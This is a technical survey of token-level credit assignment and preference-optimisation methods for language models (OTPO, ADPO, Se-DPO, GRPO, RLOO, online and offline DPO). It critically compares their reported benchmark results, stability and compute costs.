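*Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Li, Huzhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OTPO, which needs no extra models. OTPO represents each token by its vector in the model's last layer and measures its distance from every token in the other completion. It then uses optimal transport, a mathematical method, to find how to move weight from one completion's tokens to the other's over the least total distance. Tokens with a close match in the other completion get more credit. OTPO scales the credits in each completion to add up to the length of the shorter one.

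Matches get more credit because the parts of an answer that address the question tend to appear in both completions. This is an odd basis for credit, since shared content doesn't explain why one completion won. Matching could still help where the two texts differ at the same point, such as "18" in one solution and "16" in the other.

The scaling probably matters more than the matching. In the earlier pair, with 100 preferred and 200 dispreferred tokens, scaling changes DPO's starting totals from +5 and −10 to +5 and −5. Li and colleagues tested scaling and matching separately on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with UltraFeedback prompts.

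| Credit | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, plain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for every token (DPO) | 48.1% | 51.5% |
| Random tokens left out of the longer completion (SamPO) | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Equal within each completion, totals matched | 52.6% | 46.4% |
| Optimal transport, totals matched | 53.4% | 47.6% |

Matching the totals accounts for about 85% of OTPO's length-controlled gain over DPO. Even dropping random tokens from the longer completion achieves most of that gain. All three alternatives lower the plain win rate, because the model's answers become shorter and the judge tends to favour long ones. OTPO also did well on TL;DR summaries, but Li and colleagues counted every summary above a certain length as a loss, which favours methods that produce short summaries.

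### A separate margin for each position

Autoregressive DPO (ADPO) changes the structure of the loss. Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, note that most token-level methods, TDPO among them, still apply the Bradley-Terry model to complete responses. ADPO applies it at every position:

$$\ell_{\text{ADPO}} = -\sum_i \log \sigma(m_i), \qquad m_i = \hat r^w_i - \hat r^l_i$$

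The sum is now outside the logarithm, so each position $i$ has its own weights of $\pm\beta\sigma(-m_i)$. Once the policy separates the two tokens at one position, their weights shrink without changing the weights at other positions. A position can also be a longer segment, such as one of 16 equal parts of each completion.

The pairing of positions is arbitrary, since the tenth token of one solution may be unrelated to the tenth token of the other. The derivation also treats two token-level rewards as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the preceding text. That amount cancels between the completions only while their preceding texts are the same. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their method and call their loss an approximation.

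ADPO beat DPO on all four models that Oi and colleagues trained on GSM8K, by 1.1 to 3.7 percentage points in accuracy on that benchmark and by 1.4 to 3.0 points on MATH-500. In chat training with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 40.3% to 45.8%.

A simpler effect could explain much of this. Both methods start with a weight of $\pm\beta/2$ on each token, but DPO's weight falls as the total margin grows, while ADPO's weight on a segment's tokens falls only as that segment's margin grows. The table lists the chat results beside the weights for $\beta = 0.1$ and a total margin of 2.2 spread evenly over the segments.

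| Segments per completion | Weight on each token | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | ±0.010 | 40.3% |
| 2 | ±0.025 | 41.0% |
| 16 | ±0.047 | 44.1% |
| 128 | ±0.050 | 45.8% |
| 512 | ±0.050 | 44.7% |

The win rate levels off at about the same point as the weight, which suggests that ADPO may help by continuing to train at nearly full strength rather than by directing credit to particular tokens. With many segments, the weights are almost uniform, and even a position where the two log-ratios differ by 5 has a weight of 0.038. DPO with a smaller $\beta$ also keeps its weights near their starting value for longer, so comparing it with ADPO would help separate these explanations.

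### Credits that change during training

Se-DPO uses DPO's own token terms as a source of credit and updates the credits throughout training. Zhao and colleagues start from a statistical argument. Suppose each term is a true token reward $r^*_t$ plus independent noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$. The credits that minimise the noise in the margin, for a fixed amount of signal, are

$$c_t \propto \frac{|r^*_t|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

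If two tokens have true rewards of 0.4 and 0.1 and equal noise, the first should get four times as much credit as the second. If the first token's noise variance is four times the second's, the two should get equal credit.

The true reward and the noise are both unknown, so Se-DPO replaces the reward with the size of the current term and the noise with the reference model's uncertainty about the next token. The terms fluctuate more where that uncertainty is higher. A small network turns the two numbers into a credit, and the credits in each completion average 1. The first 4% of training uses plain DPO, because all the terms start at zero.

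The credits change a great deal. In a separate run, only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth by credit early on were still there at the end, compared with 20% expected by chance. The next table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with pairs labelled by a reward model, ArmoRM. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are plain win rates.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.6% | 21.4% | 7.9 |
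| DPO | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| Credits frozen after the first phase | 41.2% | 38.3% | 8.1 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two rows to updating the credits. However, the frozen credits come from the end of a very short first phase, when the terms contain little information. Freezing credits from a fully trained DPO model would be a stronger comparison, and TIS-DPO's results suggest that such credits could work well.

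The fall on MT-Bench is also a concern, since Se-DPO left the model a full point below its score before training. With another labelling model, PairRM, the score fell to 7.4. Zhao and colleagues leave this for future work. One possible cause is that the preference loss trains both the credit network and the policy. The network can lower the loss by giving more credit to terms that already widen the margin, even if the policy's answers don't improve. Keeping the average credit at 1 doesn't prevent this.

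### Advantages from a value model

Policy-gradient methods can estimate how each step changes the chance of success. PPO's value model predicts the average future reward from the text so far, $V(s_t)$. If the reward comes only at the end, the change in value from one step to the next is

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

This has the same form as the formula for DPO's token terms, except that $V$ is now a prediction for the current policy. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the changes from step $t$ onwards and multiplies later ones by powers of $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1:

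$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The full method also has a discount factor, which is 1 here. In the books problem, suppose the policy succeeds 60% of the time from the start, 80% after the correct first step and 10% after the wrong second step, because it occasionally corrects itself. The table treats each step as one action.

| Step | Value before → after | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
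|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 ÷ 4 = 6 | 0.6 → 0.8 | +0.20 | −0.175 | −0.60 |
| 6 × 3 = 16 | 0.8 → 0.1 | −0.70 | −0.75 | −0.80 |
| The answer is 16 | 0.1 → 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the correct step gets a positive weight and the wrong one gets nearly all the blame. With $\lambda = 1$, each weight is the final reward minus the value before the step, so the correct step has a negative weight even though the value model is perfect. Whether a value model protects correct steps in failed answers therefore also depends on $\lambda$.

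Credit depends more on the value model's accuracy when $\lambda$ is lower. If the model wrongly predicts 0.5 after the first step, $\lambda = 0$ gives that step −0.1 and the wrong step only −0.4. Under $\lambda = 1$, such errors add noise but don't change the average update, because each prediction acts as a baseline that depends only on the earlier text. In long texts, even a $\lambda$ slightly below 1 greatly reduces the weight of later changes in value. If each token is an action and $\lambda$ is 0.95, a change 100 tokens later is weighted by only 0.6%, so an early token's credit comes almost entirely from the value model's predictions at nearby tokens.

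### Fresh rollouts and process rewards

The policy can supply the value estimates. It finishes the answer several times from an intermediate step, and the share of successes is the estimate for that step. These estimates have no systematic error as long as the current policy writes the continuations. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) describes VinePPO, by Kazemnejad and colleagues, as a version of PPO that replaces the value model with such estimates.

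Rollout estimates are noisy. With 8 rollouts at each point, the estimated change for the correct first step would average +0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.22, so it would often have the wrong sign. The wrong second step would be easy to detect, with an average change of −0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.18. Rollouts are therefore good at finding a step that ruins an answer, but they don't rank steps with small effects well. Cutting the first step's standard deviation to 0.1 would take 40 rollouts per point.

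The extra sampling takes a lot of computation. For an answer with ten steps of equal length, 8 rollouts from each of the nine points between steps generate as many tokens as 36 whole answers. That computation could instead be used to sample a much larger group for RLOO or GRPO, or to cover many more prompts.

A process reward model scores each step as it appears, which avoids the rollouts during training. Few developers use learned ones for reinforcement learning, which Sullivan and Koller attribute to the cost of having people label individual steps and to how easily a policy learns to exploit the resulting model. Some researchers use rollouts to produce the labels instead. This moves most of the sampling to an earlier stage, but the labels describe the policy that generated the rollouts and become less accurate as training changes the policy.

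How the update uses the scores also matters. If every plausible step earns 0.9 and the policy maximises the sum, a ten-step solution earns 9 and a five-step solution 4.5, so the policy is rewarded for adding unnecessary steps. Rewarding the change in score at each step avoids this, because the intermediate scores cancel and the sum depends only on the first and last. Rafailov and colleagues rely on the same property, which comes from an earlier theorem on reward shaping. The theorem showed that adding the change in any function of the state to the reward leaves the best policy the same.

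Pairwise training can use step labels to build its preference pairs. Liu and colleagues cite work in which GPT-4 marked the key steps in reasoning problems, and other work that used tree search to collect preferences. If the two completions in a pair are identical up to the first error, the shared text cancels out of the update, so plain DPO acts only on the text from that error onward.

Step labels are harder to get for ordinary preferences than for mathematics. A person can check whether $6 \times 3 = 16$, but Oi and colleagues consider it unrealistic to ask users to judge single tokens in unfinished responses. A reward model trained on finished texts is also poorly suited to judging unfinished responses, because they are unlike anything in its training data.

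### Shared openings in GRPO

Sullivan and Koller prove that GRPO already gives credit to steps when completions begin with the same text. The gradient of a shared token is identical in every completion that contains it after the same preceding text, so the weights add up. If $S$ is the set of completions that share an opening and $\bar r_S$ is their average reward, the total weight on each token of that opening is

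$$\sum_{i \in S} \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma} = |S|\,\frac{\bar r_S - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

GRPO would make the same update if a process reward model had scored the opening at $\bar r_S$. The other completions that share this opening serve as rollouts from the point where they diverge.

Suppose four answers to the books problem have rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the first three all begin with "24 ÷ 4 = 6". Their weights are +1, +1 and −1, so that step gets a total of +1 even though one of the three answers failed. The fourth answer begins with "24 × 4 = 96", and that step gets −1. GRPO therefore credits the correct step and penalises the wrong one without any step labels.

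The proof requires the openings to match token for token from the first word, so "24/4 = 6" would count as a different step. The loss must also weight all tokens equally, as in DAPO, because dividing by completion length would give shorter completions more influence over the opening's credit. Finally, training must make only one update per batch, which keeps the probability ratios at 1 and prevents clipping.

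To see how often answers share an opening, Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on mathematics problems with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. All but 12 of 6,700 groups of six answers, and all 1,100 groups of 36, contained a shared opening. Two answers that start with the same word are enough to meet this criterion, so the share of tokens inside shared openings is more informative. That share rose sharply as accuracy levelled off.

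Long answers are likely to share only a small fraction of their opening tokens while the policy still varies its output. If two answers agree on each next token 98% of the time, they share about 49 tokens on average before diverging. With 35 other answers in the group, an answer's longest match would average about 200 tokens, or 5% of a 4,000-token answer. An error after that point still spreads its negative weight over all the correct steps around it.

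Sullivan and Koller see a flaw in the factor $|S|$. In one of their examples, six completions have an average reward of 0.42, and three of them share an opening but score 1, 0 and 0. The opening's average is only 0.33, so GRPO lowers its probability three times over, although it leads to the best answer in the group. Their remedy, λ-GRPO, divides each token's weight by the number of completions that share it. (This λ is unrelated to the one in GAE.)

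The factor suits the goal of raising the average reward. An opening that the policy writes more often should count for more, and this one does lead to worse results on average than the others. Dividing by $|S|$ changes the objective so that training changes the probability of common openings more slowly, which can help a policy keep a promising opening until it has learned to finish it.

An artificial test supports this reading. A small GPT-2 model made four choices in a row to follow a path through a tree. The best path had a reward of 1, paths that began like it had a negative reward, and all others had a reward of 0.7. In one setting, the model trained with plain GRPO ended up never taking the best path, while the model trained with λ-GRPO took it 75% of the time. The differences were smaller on real problems. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, with and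 without a KL penalty.

| Model and penalty | Before training | GRPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, none | 51.8 | 48.4 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 0.04 | 51.8 | 53.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, none | 8.1 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 0.04 | 8.1 | 10.0 | 9.7 |

The largest gain is over a GRPO run that left the model worse than it was before training, so part of the gain may come from more stable training. λ-GRPO also reached its best validation accuracy in less than half as many training steps. Because λ-GRPO adds no information about which reasoning steps are right, these results show that the weights on individual tokens matter, but not how much a better estimate of each step's value would help.

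### When one weight per completion is enough

Whole-completion credit is reasonable when the reward arrives only at the end. With fresh samples and a suitable baseline, its average update is already correct, so finer credit can reduce noise but cannot improve that average. Appending a token is also deterministic. In a game or a conversation, chance events between an action and the outcome make credit harder to assign, but when a model writes an essay, only its own later choices come between a token and the reward. Consistent with this, Ahmadian and colleagues found that preference training didn't need to model partial completions.

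The case weakens as completions get longer. Suppose one token decides the outcome, and all token gradients are equally large and unrelated to one another. A uniform weight then adds noise from every other token, and the number of samples needed to average it out grows in proportion to length. DeepSeek-R1's answers to competition problems average 23,000 tokens, so by this estimate they need 46 times as many samples as 500-token replies. The true ratio is probably lower, because the model is almost certain of many tokens in long solutions, and these tokens have tiny gradients.

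For chat replies, the newer results are only weak evidence against assigning credit to whole completions. Most of OTPO's gain comes from balancing the lengths, ADPO's may come from weights that shrink more slowly, and Se-DPO scores lower on MT-Bench despite its gain. Safety training is a more plausible exception, since a few words can make an answer harmful, and TIS-DPO's gains are much larger in safety than in general quality.

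The most direct evidence that locating errors helps comes from mathematics. Oi and colleagues include results for cDPO, a method by Lin and colleagues that estimates which tokens in a wrong solution are critical and penalises those more. On GSM8K, cDPO raised accuracy over DPO from 67.8% to 72.9% for DeepSeek-Math-7B and from 87.0% to 91.0% for Qwen-3-8B, even though these grade-school problems take only a few steps. On the harder MATH-500, it improved the same two models by 1.4 and 3 points but lowered the scores of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B by 1.2 points each. cDPO also used twice the learning rate of DPO, so the extra penalty on critical tokens may not account for the whole difference.

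The λ-GRPO experiments extend the evidence to answers of up to 4,096 tokens, but the noise argument applies most strongly to much longer reasoning and to agents that call tools over many turns, where the tools' outputs add further randomness. For these tasks, a few dozen rollouts could be worth the compute if they reveal one early mistake that ruined an hour of work.

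## Measured stability and efficiency of the two approaches

Researchers call a training method stable if it gives similar results across random seeds or avoids collapse, a sudden loss of quality after which the model writes malformed or repetitive text. They also call a method stable if it keeps the policy near the reference model or tolerates changes to settings such as the learning rate and $\beta$. A method can have some of these properties without the others. It can also be stable without teaching the model anything, since a policy that never leaves the reference model gives the same result with every seed.

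Efficiency is the quality gained per human label, per sampled completion or per unit of compute, and the choice of unit can change which method ranks higher. DPO on a fixed dataset saves compute because it samples no completions during training. RLOO needs many samples, but a reward model fitted to the same labels can score any number of them, so RLOO may learn more from each label.

In most comparisons, DPO is trained on fixed pairs and advantage methods on fresh samples. If RLOO then performs better, the cause may be the fresh samples rather than its update weights. *DDO-RM* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which methods that use a reward model are compared using the same reward model, prompt distribution and generation budget. Ordinary DPO cannot meet this standard because it doesn't use a reward model.

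### REINFORCE, RLOO and DPO in 2024

Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on the TL;DR summaries, and both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on Anthropic-HH. TL;DR contains about 93,000 human comparisons and Anthropic-HH about 112,000. DPO used these comparisons directly, while the other methods used a reward model fitted to them. For 1,000 test prompts, GPT-4 then compared each model's answer with the dataset's reference summary or preferred reply.

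The experiments included RAFT, a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning that trains only on the best of several completions per prompt. REINFORCE treated the whole completion as one action and used a running average of rewards as its baseline. Like PPO, "vanilla policy gradient" treated each token as an action and used a value model, but it had no clipping. The table gives win rates in per cent.

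| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, 4 samples | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RAFT, 2 samples | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

Ahmadian and colleagues state that vanilla policy gradient, the most basic form of REINFORCE with a learned baseline, beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 points, although the smallest lead in their table is 2.8. The largest lead is weak evidence about PPO in general, because the PPO-trained Llama model's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO with four samples, which suggests that this run went wrong. They also tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO.

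With four samples, RLOO beat DPO by 11.3, 4.7 and 2.2 points. A win rate measured on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 11.3-point lead on TL;DR is convincing, but the 2.2-point lead with Llama could be chance. DPO beat REINFORCE and PPO in both HH columns. With Llama, the advantage methods differed by up to 32 points, far more than the gap between RLOO and DPO.

The comparison of RLOO with RAFT is better controlled, because both methods used the same reward model and the same number of fresh samples. RLOO scored higher in every column, by an average of about 5 points with two samples and 2.4 with four. Its reward with two samples also equaled or exceeded RAFT's with four. The completions that RAFT discarded therefore contained useful information.

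RLOO was also less sensitive than RAFT to errors in the reward. When Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 or 5 to the reward model's scores, RAFT's reward fell much further than RLOO's. Noise can put a poor completion at the top of the ranking, and RAFT then trains on that completion alone. RAFT was also more sensitive to a heavier KL penalty. With $\beta$ between 0.25 and 1, it got less reward than RLOO and still moved further from the reference model. Ahmadian and colleagues did not include DPO in either test.

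### Why the simpler methods worked

Ahmadian and colleagues trained the Llama model using PPO with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward was highest at 1, the setting with the most noise and the least bias, and fell with each lower value, so the harm from added bias outweighed the benefit of less noise.

They attribute this to starting from a fine-tuned language model, which has a vocabulary of some 32,000 tokens but gives substantial probability to only a few at each step. After the first token of an answer, their Llama model put about 60% of its probability on the most likely token and more than 90% on the top 16. Samples from such a model vary less than you would expect from the size of its vocabulary.

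PPO's clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm. Removing the probability ratio as well helped slightly. These runs took only two gradient steps on each batch, so the policy had little time to move away from the one that generated the samples. The result therefore does not show that clipping is unnecessary when training reuses older data.

The evidence on partial completions comes from comparing REINFORCE with vanilla policy gradient. REINFORCE led by 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points and did not need a value model. The leads are small, and the two methods differ in their baselines as well as in their treatment of tokens, so the safest conclusion is that per-token modelling brought no benefit here. The answers were short, and the previous section gave reasons to expect a different result for long reasoning.

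A later experiment produced the opposite order for RLOO and DPO. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B with DPO, RLOO and a third method, ORPO, and found that DPO's completions earned the highest reward in a check on 1,000 generations. The result is weak evidence for either method because the study was about racial bias, the RLOO run used an existing reward model while DPO learned from the human labels in Anthropic-HH, and the researchers warn that their settings may not have been optimal.

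### DPO with fresh samples

DPO can work without a fixed dataset. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes online DPO, in which the current policy generates several completions for each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst become a preference pair. The policy then takes a step on the usual DPO loss, and the process repeats with new completions.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* to separate the effect of the data from that of the loss. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each DPO pair consisted of a random correct completion and a random wrong one. For chat, the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the completions for both DPO and GRPO.

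The experiments also varied how often the model that generates the completions received the newest parameters. Offline DPO used completions from the starting model throughout. Semi-online DPO updated the generating model every 5, 10 or 100 steps, and fully online DPO updated it at every step. The table shows accuracy for models trained on mathematics, then scores for models trained on chat. GPT-4-1106 judged AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard.

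| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, every 5 steps | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
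| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Training on fresh samples raised DPO's accuracy on MATH-500 by 5 points. Replacing online DPO with GRPO then changed accuracy by 0.6 points, about half the standard error of either score. Those standard errors come from sampling 50 solutions per problem, not from repeated training runs, so even a somewhat larger difference would have been uncertain.

Online DPO scored 7.9 points higher than GRPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.9 points lower on Arena-Hard. Both differences exceed the stated error. Offline DPO scored far below both methods on both benchmarks.

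The GRPO formula that Lanchantin and colleagues give omits the divisions by standard deviation and by length, as Dr. GRPO does. The result therefore applies at least as much to RLOO as to standard GRPO.

In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) tested the same question by changing the data while keeping each loss fixed. They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct with DPO, KTO and GRPO, first on completions from other models and then on fresh samples, with the same prompts, reward model and number of examples. Fresh samples multiplied the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 1.3 to 1.6, depending on the loss. Similarly, Pan and colleagues found that a small share of on-policy data improved DPO.

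### Making old data work

The benefit of fresh samples also depends on how training handles old ones. The *Humanline* method regularly replaces the reference model with the policy from the previous step, and limits each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before computing the loss. With these changes, all three losses matched their online versions when the training completions came from other models.

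Updating the reference model accounted for most of the gain. The data still mattered, because DPO did worse on the quarter of completions to which the starting model assigned the lowest probabilities. This agrees with earlier evidence that unlikely completions cause problems in pairwise training.

Liu and colleagues derive the method from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge probabilities, but the results do not depend on that explanation. The method also helped on mathematics, where human perception has no obvious bearing on whether an answer is correct. Limiting how far each step moves the policy could produce the same benefit.

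The mathematics test used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on new samples collected every 64 steps instead of every step, with the total number of samples unchanged. Plain GRPO became significantly worse. With the two changes, it reached 59.3% on MATH-500, the same as fully online GRPO. Replacing the reference model at every step made the reward collapse in this setting, but replacing it every 12 to 24 steps worked.

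### Collapse and spread between runs

In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, online DPO training often diverged suddenly. Part of the cause may be the optimiser, Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size plus a small constant. If gradients are about $10^{-6}$ and the constant is $10^{-8}$, the division scales them up to nearly full-sized steps, even if they are mostly noise. A constant of $10^{-4}$ makes those steps about a hundred times smaller. Raising the constant made training more stable. DPO may be especially prone to this problem because its update weights shrink as the policy learns to separate the pairs.

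Other failures depended on the task. On mathematics, models trained with DPO began giving very short, less accurate answers when the reference model stayed fixed. On chat, training was too unstable when the model that writes the completions was updated only every 100 steps, although the same interval had worked for mathematics. The version of GRPO that divides by completion length was also less stable.

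Online training on mathematics also made the policy much less varied. Lanchantin and colleagues found that the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, fell sharply under both DPO and GRPO. They tried to prevent this in DPO by rewarding entropy directly, but could not keep entropy steady. Entropy fell less in chat training, perhaps because a reward model's graded scores leave room for gradual improvement.

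Drift can also damage skills outside the training task. Online DPO on chat alone lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. After training on chat and mathematics together, accuracy was 57.3%. Lanchantin and colleagues ran these tests only with online DPO, so the results do not show whether GRPO would have caused less forgetting.

*Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to interpret players' search queries, using a reward with several components. GRPO became unstable on this combined reward. An offline relative of DPO, which compares whole groups of completions from a fixed earlier model, gave better results. Normalising each component separately stopped the erratic behaviour but made the search rankings much worse. With a single reward for the final search result, the gap between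 the two methods disappeared. The instability therefore came from the combination of GRPO, fresh samples and a mixed reward, so the comparison does not show that the update weights alone caused it.

There is less evidence on how results vary across random seeds. In *Pairwise Ranking Outperforms Single-Action RL for Offline Explanation Selection* (2026), DPO varied least of all the reinforcement learning variants, with a standard deviation of 0.0006 in F1, an accuracy score between 0 and 1. But the policy in that study chose one explanation from a fixed list rather than writing text. DPO may have varied less because it learned from many pairs at each step, while PPO and GRPO learned from one sampled choice.

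### A task where DPO failed at every setting

In *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a much larger difference between DPO and GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to choose which of four genetic analysis tools to run before a second, frozen model, Qwen3-8B, answered a multiple-choice question about DNA. The four tools allow 16 combinations, including using none, so they could compute the reward for every combination on all 2,002 training questions.

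Without tools, the second model answered 39.28% of the GenomeQA test questions correctly. Seven checkpoints from DPO training with $\beta$ at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 all scored between 38.97% and 39.33%, because the policy had almost stopped choosing tools. DPO was very insensitive to its settings only because every setting failed. GRPO levelled off at about 45.5%, and four other GRPO configurations scored between 43.9% and 45.6%.

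GRPO avoided DPO's collapse, but it plateaued and learned little that was useful about which tools to choose. On the first benchmark, choosing tools at random scored 45.3%, and always running all four scored 49.4%. On a second benchmark, GenBench-X, GRPO scored 51.9% and random choice scored 54.2%. By the end of training, about 80% of GRPO's groups had no differences in reward.

The rewards also differed. DPO's labels came from a reward of +1 or −1 for the answer plus a small bonus for using fewer tools. Apart from a small term for format, GRPO's reward depended only on whether the tools had changed the answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The table shows two worked examples.

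| Question | DPO's labels: rewards compared | Gap | GRPO's reward for the same choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second model is right with or without tools | No tools 1.1, all four 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 and 0 |
| The second model is right only with one particular tool | That tool 1.05, no tools −0.9 | 1.95 | 1 and 0 |

DPO would give both pairs the same weight at the start of training, while RLOO would give the second almost ten times the weight of the first. The empty choice was the preferred completion in 58.1% of DPO's pairs, so the policy could have settled on it because DPO ignores the size of the reward gap. GRPO's reward did not favor the empty choice in the first case.

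Liu and colleagues also trained a model using the exact average reward over all 16 choices, which amounts to an advantage method without sampling. It used the same reward as DPO's labels, but it reached 52.6% and chose no tools on only 0.2% of questions, so the reward did not make the collapse inevitable. Supervised fine-tuning on the best choices came close to the same collapse. Its most likely choice was no tools on 92.8% of questions, which shows that equal and opposite weights are not the only cause of this failure.

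The result may carry over to other tasks where one short answer is usually best by a small margin. It is much weaker evidence about chat or long solutions, where no single completion wins most of the comparisons. The researchers repeated the evaluation with five answering models and three benchmarks, and DPO stayed within 0.41 points of the no-tool score in all 15 combinations. However, every combination tested the same policy from a single training run. The researchers also did not try online DPO, which would have helped to separate the effect of the loss from that of the fixed pairs.

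### What each method costs

The table compares resource use when a reward model provides the reward and training uses a KL penalty. For verifiable rewards, a program replaces the reward model. Online DPO samples $K$ completions per prompt, and the group methods sample $G$.

| Method | Large models in memory | New samples and reward calls per prompt | Completions in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 2: policy, reference | 0 | 2 |
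| Online DPO | 3: adds the reward model | $K$ | 2 |
| RLOO, GRPO | 3: same as online DPO | $G$ | $G$ |
| PPO | 4: adds the value model | 1 or more | All |

Offline DPO can run with one model in memory, because developers can compute the reference model's probabilities in advance and then unload that model. Online methods often need an extra copy of the policy for fast sampling. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 processors for training and 8 more for generating completions.

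As a rough estimate, suppose each prompt gets eight completions of equal length, all the models are the same size, and one forward pass over a completion takes one unit of compute. A backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about two. Sampling and scoring the completions then take 16 units under either online method. GRPO uses another 24 to update the policy on all eight completions and 8 to run the reference model, for a total of 48. Online DPO trains on only two of the eight, so it uses 6 and 2 for these steps, for a total of 24. Offline DPO on one existing pair needs no sampling or scoring, so it takes 8.

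These counts underestimate how long sampling takes, because a model writes one token at a time and leaves much of the hardware idle. By the same arithmetic, online GRPO should take 1.5 times as long as offline GRPO, which trains on existing completions. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh measured more than 12 times the running time. Their modified version of offline GRPO took about twice as long as the plain version and matched the quality of online GRPO. Online DPO's smaller update saves memory, but it saves less time than the count of 24 against 48 suggests. Smaller groups reduce the amount of sampling, as the experiments with 2-GRPO showed.

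Reusing old samples also saves time by letting generation and training run in parallel. When the model that generates completions gets new parameters only every 100 steps, it can produce completions for all those steps without either process waiting for the other. This matters most for agents, whose attempts at a task can take very different amounts of time.

Reward calls can also take up most of the compute. In the genomic task, each call ran the 8-billion-parameter answering model. A standard GRPO schedule would need 76,800 calls, while scoring every choice for every training question took 32,032. DPO's pairs were built from the same complete set of scores, so DPO needed those 32,032 calls too. Scoring every choice is only feasible in tasks with few possible actions, and would not work for essay writing because nobody can list every possible essay.

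### Differences that remain with matched data

The comparisons vary widely in what they hold equal. In the next table, "compute" includes the cost of sampling.

| Comparison | Completions | Reward source | Compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadian and colleagues, RLOO and RAFT | Both fresh | Same | Same number of samples | RLOO ahead by 0.8 to 9.9 points |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO and GRPO | Both fresh | Same | Same hardware, smaller DPO update | Equal on mathematics, mixed on chat |
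| Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, online and offline data | Fresh or old, with the same loss | Same | Unequal | Fresh ahead by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Ahmadian and colleagues, RLOO and DPO | Fresh for RLOO only | Same human labels | Unequal | RLOO ahead by 2.2 to 11.3 points with four samples |
| Barnhart and colleagues, RLOO and DPO | Fresh for RLOO only | Different | Unequal | DPO ahead on reward |
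| Liu, Ma and colleagues, GRPO and DPO | Fresh for GRPO only | Different | Unequal | GRPO ahead by about 6 points |

GRPO's large accuracy advantage over DPO appears only where DPO has no fresh samples. Lanchantin and colleagues also changed the weights on completions more directly, by replacing DPO's single pair with every combination of a correct and a wrong completion from the group. They saw no substantial change, even when they added the GRPO loss to this version. We would expect this from the pairwise form of GRPO's update.

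Fresh samples also seem to weaken likelihood displacement. In the mathematics runs, the preferred completions lost little probability, and adding a supervised term to raise that probability did not help. Razin and colleagues had found severe displacement when training on pairs of the model's own answers, but in most of those pairs both answers were refusals. The mathematics pairs always contained one correct and one wrong answer, and online training kept replacing them with new pairs.

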